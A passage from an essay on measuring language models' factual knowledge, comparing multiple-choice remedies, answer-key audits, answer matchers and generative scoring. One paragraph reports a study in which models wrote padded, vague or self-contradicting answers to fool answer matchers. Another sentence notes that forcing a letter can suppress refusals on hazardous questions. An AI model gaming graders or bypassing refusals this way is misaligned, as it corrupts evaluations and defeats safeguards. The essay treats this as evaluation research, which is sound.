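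Reordering alone probably didn't cause much of the fall. If it had, GPT-6 Astra should often have switched from the gold answer to one of the original distractors. It did so 11 times, and it also answered 11 questions correctly with ten options after missing them with five. But the new order could have made some borrowed options more attractive than they would have been at the end of the list. Bayram has designed but not yet run a test of this, in which one version leaves the original options at A to E and adds the borrowed ones as F to J.

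Bayram doesn't offer the ten-option scores as a better measure of knowledge or as a way to rank models, which seems right. Scores can fall because a test requires more knowledge or because it marks more correct answers wrong, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

### What the remedies cost

The safest remedy is to keep only relations with one answer, as BEAR does. This excludes neighbours, children, founders and many other subjects, so the test measures a narrower kind of knowledge. A tester can sometimes still include such a fact by making the question more specific. "Which country borders Germany to the north?" has only one answer, but someone has to write questions like this by hand instead of generating them from a template.

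The other remedies keep the many-valued relations and change either the answer set or the scoring. The table applies them to three models on the question of Germany's neighbours, with Poland as the gold answer and nine random distractors. The first model gives all nine neighbours the same score, above every other country. The second ranks Poland first and everything else at random, and the third does the same with France. The last column gives K, the share of true-false pairs in which the true answer scores higher, over all nine neighbours and the 183 other countries.

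| Model knows | No remedy | True distractors removed | Any true answer counts | All pairs (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine neighbours | 83% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Only Poland | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.56 |
| Only France | 10% | 10% | 17% | 0.56 |

Removing the other known true answers from the options is the easiest of these, since it takes one lookup per question. This corrects the first model's score, but Poland is still the only correct answer offered. The second model therefore looks as good as the first, and the third appears to be guessing. Using each neighbour in turn as the gold answer would fix this, but it would require nine items for one subject.

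Counting any true answer as correct is also fair to the first model. But a model then needs to know only one neighbour to answer correctly whenever that neighbour is among the options, and the chance level rises from 10% to about 14% here because some items contain several right answers. The chance level would vary from subject to subject, so a correction for guessing would have to use each item's own level.

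K separates the model that knows everything from the two that each know one fact, and it treats those two alike. The price is a score for every candidate, 192 in this case, and a complete list of the true answers. K is fairly tolerant of gaps in that list. If Denmark were missing, the tester would count it as false, and the first model's K would fall only to 0.997 on average. K*, which requires every pair to be right, is not tolerant at all. The model would pass only if Denmark happened to rank last of the nine neighbours, which is one time in nine. (An older test called KAMEL, which Wiland and colleagues discuss, has the model write a list of up to ten answers and checks how many are right and how many are missing.)

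All of these depend on a list of true answers, which many questions don't have. Asking a model to avoid true distractors is an easy substitute. Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, did this for a set of 1,000 spoken questions, some of which had several accepted answers. They took the first accepted answer as gold and had GPT-4o-mini write three distractors, warning it that the gold answer might be one of many. Their prompt gives the example of a leap year, where 2000 and 2012 would be bad distractors for 2004. The prompt doesn't include the other accepted answers. Comparing the distractors with those would take very little work. Bayram's Gemma model was given a similar warning, and the results suggest it often wasn't enough.

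Bayram recommends verifying each added option, and accepting fewer options or rejecting the question when five good ones can't be found. For negative questions, which ask for the exception, this means checking that no new option is also an exception. Verification handles every kind of true distractor, including those that no database would reveal, but it is slow. At half a minute for each of the 60,000 borrowed options, one reviewer would need 500 hours, and the audit suggests that one reviewer isn't enough. Rejecting questions also changes what the test covers, since the remaining questions will tend to be those with clear-cut alternatives. Accepting fewer options reduces this change but leaves questions with different chance levels.

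A tester can reduce the work by using models' answers to choose which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of these questions, both from a school exam, had the wrong answer marked as correct. The others were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question.

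In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replace the distractors with names of unrelated cities, which should make the gold answer obvious. If several models still don't choose it, a person checks the item. This method can expose a wrong key or a garbled question, but not a distractor that is also correct, because it removes the original distractors.

Land and Bikel's method looks at which models disagree with the key. It fits a curve to each item that gives the chance that a model of ability θ agrees:

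$$P(\text{agrees with key}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and c and d are the levels of agreement with the key for very weak and very strong models. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. The method fits the curve with d fixed at 1, then with d fixed at 0, and flags the item if the second fit is better, meaning that agreement with the key falls as models get stronger.

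Land and Bikel applied the curve-fitting method to 114 models and about 21,000 items, most of them pairs of replies rather than factual questions. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label, according to GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' assessments. A simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten best models gave an answer that differs from the key, reached 91.5%, so a tester can get most of the benefit without fitting curves.

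Strong models can also share a mistake, in which case a correct key is flagged just as a wrong one would be. If the tester changed every flagged key to the models' most common answer, the test would reward that mistake. A person has to check the flagged items against a source, and any that remain in doubt are better left out of the score.

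## Choosing among given answers compared with producing one

In generative scoring, the model sees the question without any options and writes its own answer, which a person, a program or another model then grades. This avoids distractors that happen to be true, a preference for certain option positions, and clues in the options. But the grader has to decide whether the written answer is right, and a model may fail to write an answer that it would have picked from a list.

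### One set of probabilities, two results

Forced choice takes the highest-scoring answer from the answer set. A model that writes its answer instead picks one token after another from its whole vocabulary V. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, step t is

$$r_t = \arg\max_{v \in V} P(v \mid q, r_{<t})$$

A model that produces its own answer can give any string, and usually nobody can list every string that would be correct.

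Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the token after "The capital of France is":

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| a | 0.60 |
| Paris | 0.05 |
| Lyon | 0.01 |
| all others together | 0.34 |

If the options are Paris and Lyon, forced choice compares their probabilities, 0.05 and 0.01, and the model gets the item right. If the model writes greedily, it starts with "a", the most probable token, and may continue with "city of contrasts", never naming a city. Sampling from the same probabilities would start with "Paris" only one time in 20.

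Both results are accurate because, as in the blank-filling tests, the sentence can be completed with either a description or a name. Asking for the name of a city could move most of the probability to "Paris" without teaching the model anything. A tester who uses written answers should therefore ask a direct question and specify the kind of answer.

If a model produces the right answer by greedy decoding, it will also choose that answer over the distractors, provided the prompt is the same and each answer is one token. For example, if it writes "Paris", then "Paris" has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, which includes every distractor. With longer answers, the model can produce the right answer and still choose a distractor. Suppose the right answer is New York, and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.40, "York" after "New" 0.50, and "Mumbai" 0.30. Greedy decoding starts with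 "New" and writes "New York". Forced choice compares the probabilities of the whole names, which are 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 for New York and 0.30 for Mumbai, and picks Mumbai.

Writing an answer is often harder than choosing one. Chandak and colleagues compare both with verifying, which means judging whether a single answer is right. A model that can verify answers can also choose between them, by checking the options one at a time. But a model that can choose can't necessarily verify, because choosing relies on a guarantee that one option is right. If a question has only one right answer, a model that can produce it can verify other answers by comparing them with it. Producing an answer gets easier when several are right. A model needs to know only one of Germany's nine neighbours to name one, but it needs to know all nine to judge any country it is given.

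Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen models of every size did much better at choosing an answer than at writing one on MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition problems. With answer options, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already seemed close to the maximum score. Without them, even the 32-billion-parameter models answered only about 60% of questions correctly.

### How graders go wrong

The simplest grader is exact match, which accepts a response only if it is identical to an entry on a list of accepted names. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured its errors on 141 answers that two models had written to factual questions. People judged 115 of the answers correct. Exact match rejected 48 of these, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any response that contains a listed name reduced the rejections to 19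 but let two wrong answers through. (A response such as "Lyon, not Paris" contains "Paris".)

The researchers then compared more graders on 384 answers from five older systems, including ChatGPT. The table shows the average credit each grader gave to wrong answers and withheld from correct ones.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
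| Overlap of words | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Response contains an accepted name | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Model that sees the accepted names | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Model that also sees retrieved facts | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact match did even worse here, probably because chatbots tend to answer in whole sentences.

The fourth row is a form of answer matching, in which a second model checks whether the response means the same as the gold answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) already included grading against a reference solution among its three ways of using a model as a judge. A matcher can recognise a paraphrase, but it doesn't help much when the list of accepted answers is incomplete. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers their dataset marks as wrong are factually correct. In an earlier sample of 26 such answers, models that saw only the list gave average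 scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while models that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

The last row is for FactForm, the researchers' own grader. It accepts any response that matches the list and checks the others against a note on the facts. A model writes this note from Wikipedia passages without access to the response, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards passages that seem to support it.

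Two other studies found that matchers are too strict. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a riddle test, individual models rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's grades with human grades on legal questions. People accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while the grading model accepted 62.1%, often rejecting answers that were true but less specific than the official one.

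Using several models as graders helps only if they make different mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them make. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) takes the majority vote of three models from different companies, and its automatic scores agreed with human scores on 95% of a sample of 200 responses. But the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors.

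A judge model without the gold answer has to be able to answer the question itself. Chandak and colleagues found that such judges are too lenient. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were the judges, more than 80% of their grading errors came from accepting wrong answers. Supplying the gold answer removes most of this problem, since recognising a paraphrase is usually easier than answering the question.

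A matcher also needs a rule for answers that are more or less specific than the gold answer. Chandak's group requires a response to contain at least as much information as the gold answer, so "Labrador" is accepted when the gold answer is "dog", but not the reverse. The rule also lets a response include additional answers that could be correct, which might reward a model for listing several guesses.

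Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether models could fool answer matchers. They had two models write padded answers, vague answers that covered several possibilities, and answers that began correctly and then contradicted themselves. Three of the four matchers gave these lower average scores than ordinary answers. The fourth, Gemma-2-2B, scored nearly everything too high and sometimes accepted every answer in a set. Right-or-wrong verdicts were also harder to manipulate than scores between 0 and 1. But the models used the same fixed instructions for every question, so the results don't show how well a matcher would do against a model trained to fool it.

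Scores on a scale raise another problem, because the tester has to choose a pass mark. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which tests video understanding, a judge rated written answers from 0 to 100. In a typical version of the test, about 80% of the answers received a rating between those two extremes. Raising the pass mark increased the advantage of multiple choice over written answers. Part of that advantage came from the grading, since a written answer could lose credit just for describing the right event in different words.

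### Finding the letter in a written response

Some tests lie between the two methods. The model sees lettered options but writes a response, often with its reasoning, and a program tries to identify the letter the model chose. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, checked how often this works on responses from eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to a corrected version of MMLU. People read 1,000 responses and noted the letter each one chose, if any. The table gives the agreement with these notes as Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

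| Way of finding the letter | No instructions | Reasoning first | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| Letter with the highest first-token probability | 74.7 | not possible | 94.1 |
| Model trained to extract answers (8B) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

The second row is letter scoring. Without a fixed format, the letter with the highest logit often differed from the letter the model chose in its written answer.

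Failure to extract a model's answer can hide a real improvement in accuracy. When the models reasoned first, the search for set phrases found no answer letter in 8.2% of responses, and these counted as wrong. By this measure, average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with a fixed format, so reasoning appeared not to help. With the trained extractor, average accuracy was 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% with the fixed format.

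Responses may also contradict themselves. One response stated that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". People marked such responses as invalid, but the extractor usually accepted the final letter. Molfese and colleagues made 1,000 responses of this kind, and the 8-billion-parameter extractor flagged only 1.9% of them.

When the researchers gave the extractor ambiguous responses, it sometimes answered the question itself. With one kind of ambiguous response to the MMLU questions, it reported a letter 59% of the time, and 68% of those letters were correct. A tester would have wrongly credited the model under test with those correct answers.

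Current tests deal with unreadable responses in different ways. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) passes them to a second model. That model's prompt includes the expected answer, which may encourage it to find that answer in an unclear response. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked again up to three times and counted the response as wrong if it was still unreadable. This accounted for 137 of the 1,497 errors they recorded. In those cases, the chatbot had found the right information but the program couldn't read its answer.

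### Answer matching against multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues compared the methods most directly. They started with MATH because a rule-based program can check written answers to its problems and a multiple-choice version already existed. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems, then compared the grades from each method with the program's grades for the written answers.

They measured agreement with Scott's π:

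$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} \qquad\qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

P_o is the share of verdicts that agree, P_e is the agreement expected by chance, and m is the share of "correct" verdicts, averaged over the two methods. Correcting for chance is necessary because a careless grader can agree often. If 70% of the answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees 70% of the time, but its π is about -0.18.

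| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Answer-text scoring | 0.07 |

A small model that was given the correct answer graded written answers much better than a model about 400 times its size that was not. In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice and written results disagreed, the model being tested had picked the right option but written a wrong answer.

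Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but a π of 0.43 implies that the two methods' verdicts differed on about 28% of the problems. The accuracies were close because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

These results show that multiple choice is a poor substitute for checking what a model writes. It may still measure recognition, because the results only compare it with written answers. A model that picks the right option but couldn't write the answer itself has still done the multiple-choice task correctly. The 0.07 for answer-text scoring is also weak evidence about factual knowledge. This method scores the answer directly after the question, which leaves no room for the steps of working that hard mathematics needs, but recalling the capital of Uganda needs no working.

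For questions closer to factual knowledge, the researchers used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Two of the researchers, using web searches and calculators, independently graded about 800 written responses from four models for each test. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

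On both tests, answer matching agreed with the human grades far better than the other methods did. DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without the gold answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. Good matchers are recent, however. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, was at best slightly better than multiple choice.

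Removing the options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points, and the best model tested reached about 60% without them. The ranking of the 17 models also changed. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while several models with public weights fell, including R1-Distill-Llama-70B on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the companies had optimised the rising models for conversation. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the ranking.

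Suzgun and colleagues found that six chatbots with web search ranked in the same order by accuracy whether or not they were given answer options. The questions were about BBC news stories, and for one day in April 2026 the researchers asked each one both with five options and without any. Across 850 pairs, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three models graded the answers. The choice of grader did not affect the ranking. The gap in accuracy ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

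The two findings are compatible. Suzgun's six chatbots differed widely, with accuracies from 69% to 96% in the main study, so a gap of 11 to 22 points was less likely to change their order than it would be among 17 models with closer scores. Suzgun's result suggests that a multiple-choice ranking can stay the same when the format changes, but Chandak's suggests that this shouldn't be assumed.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the gap Suzgun reports. The usual correction for guessing lowers 86.9% to 83.6%, which leaves a gap of about 13 points. Some of that must come from eliminating options and recognising details that the chatbot hadn't found or had left out. Strict grading of unexpected wording may also contribute.

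Chandak and colleagues found that running all 17 models with answer matching, using DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, cost no more than multiple choice. Using the smaller Llama 4 Scout lowered the cost. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, because they often solved the problem first and then tried to reconcile the result with the list. In one chemistry question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose 3.2 as the closest, though the correct answer was 0. The cost comparison applies to models that reason before choosing. Letter scoring is still cheaper because it needs no written response.

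A greater drawback is that more than half of the multiple-choice questions were unsuitable without their options, either because they were too vague or because they had several right answers. The remaining questions included far fewer on law, psychology and history, so a test converted this way covers different knowledge from the original.

### Models that reject their own answers

If choosing is easier than writing, a model should sometimes be able to recognise that its own answer is poor. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. The questions ask for facts, missing sentences or short passages that fit a given date and social setting, and nearly all the gold answers come from texts of the period.

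The researchers had each model choose between the historical answer and a distractor. The distractor was one of the model's own answers, which their grading system had scored below 0.5 out of 1. All the reasoning models chose the historical answer significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance, with accuracies from 71% to 84%.

This seems to reverse an earlier finding. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argued that models are better at learning to generate than at learning to understand. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On 10 of them, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list. In a summary task, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the distractors were on other topics and 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

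The 2023 study compared models with people, while *Chronologic* compares a model's choices with its own writing, so the contrast between their results is less sharp than it looks. A model can choose better than it writes and still choose less well than a person. Underwood and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because imitating the past is unusually easy to criticise and hard to do, or because reasoning has improved models' ability to judge more than to write.

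The evidence for factual knowledge is indirect. The strongest models answered more than 90% of *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions correctly, so most of their poor answers probably came from the writing tasks, where an authentic passage may stand out by its style. The models also preferred their own poor answer to the historical one in 16% to 29% of cases, so they can't be relied on to correct themselves. In practice, they also wouldn't have the historical answer to compare with.

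### What forced choice does better

Forced-choice tests are cheap to run and need no judge. Repeating a test with the same model, items and scoring rule gives the same result, apart from small computational differences. But when Feng and colleagues ran their judges twice, the scores differed slightly. A company may also withdraw a model used as a judge, although Chandak and colleagues point out that testers can now use matchers with public weights.

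It also works on models that have had no training in answering questions. Such a model may continue a question with another question, which makes its written answers a poor guide to what it learned. *Chronologic* contains a clear example, because the researchers scored some models both ways. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and learned only from text written before about 1930. These are the results on knowledge and inference questions:

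| Model | Answer-text scoring | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, untuned | 44.0% | 20.3% |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 25.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.0% | 50.2% |

(For the largest model, the written answers come from the instruction-tuned version.) The untuned Talkie ranks first when the researchers score the text of given answers and last when the models write their own. Instruction tuning lowered Talkie's first score by 19 points and raised its second by 2, so tuning could appear to have done serious damage or helped slightly, depending on which method a tester used. The columns aren't on the same scale, because guessing can produce a score well above zero only in the first.

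Underwood and colleagues conclude that the two scores measure different things. The probabilities show how well a model reflects the way people wrote at the time, so a historian could use them to study how likely a statement was in 1850 or 1910. A good written answer shows only that the model can produce at least one suitable response, perhaps after long reasoning.

Forced choice can also detect knowledge that a model doesn't express in its written answers. For example, Gekhman's probe ranked some answers first that the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. Requiring a letter can also get an answer from a model that would refuse an open question, as Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) with questions on hazardous knowledge.

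The right method therefore depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Answer-text scoring | Does the model give the true answer a higher score than these false ones? |
| Letter scoring | Can the model pick out the true answer when it sees all the options? |
| Judging one answer at a time | Can the model tell whether a given answer is true? |
| Generative scoring | Does the model give a true answer when someone asks? |

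A company that wants to know how often its chatbot will misinform people needs answers that the model writes itself. Forced choice is more useful to researchers who follow a model through its early training or check whether it has really lost a body of knowledge, because a missing or clumsy reply is weak evidence of what the model knows.

Running both methods on the same items also helps explain the errors. In Suzgun's test, the chatbots must have chosen correctly but written a wrong answer in at least 16% of the pairs. A tester could check whether those pairs involved ruling out the other options, vague questions or strict grading. Items that a model answers correctly in writing but gets wrong from a list should be rarer. These are worth checking by hand because the answer key may be wrong, a distractor may also be true or the model may prefer one position in the list.
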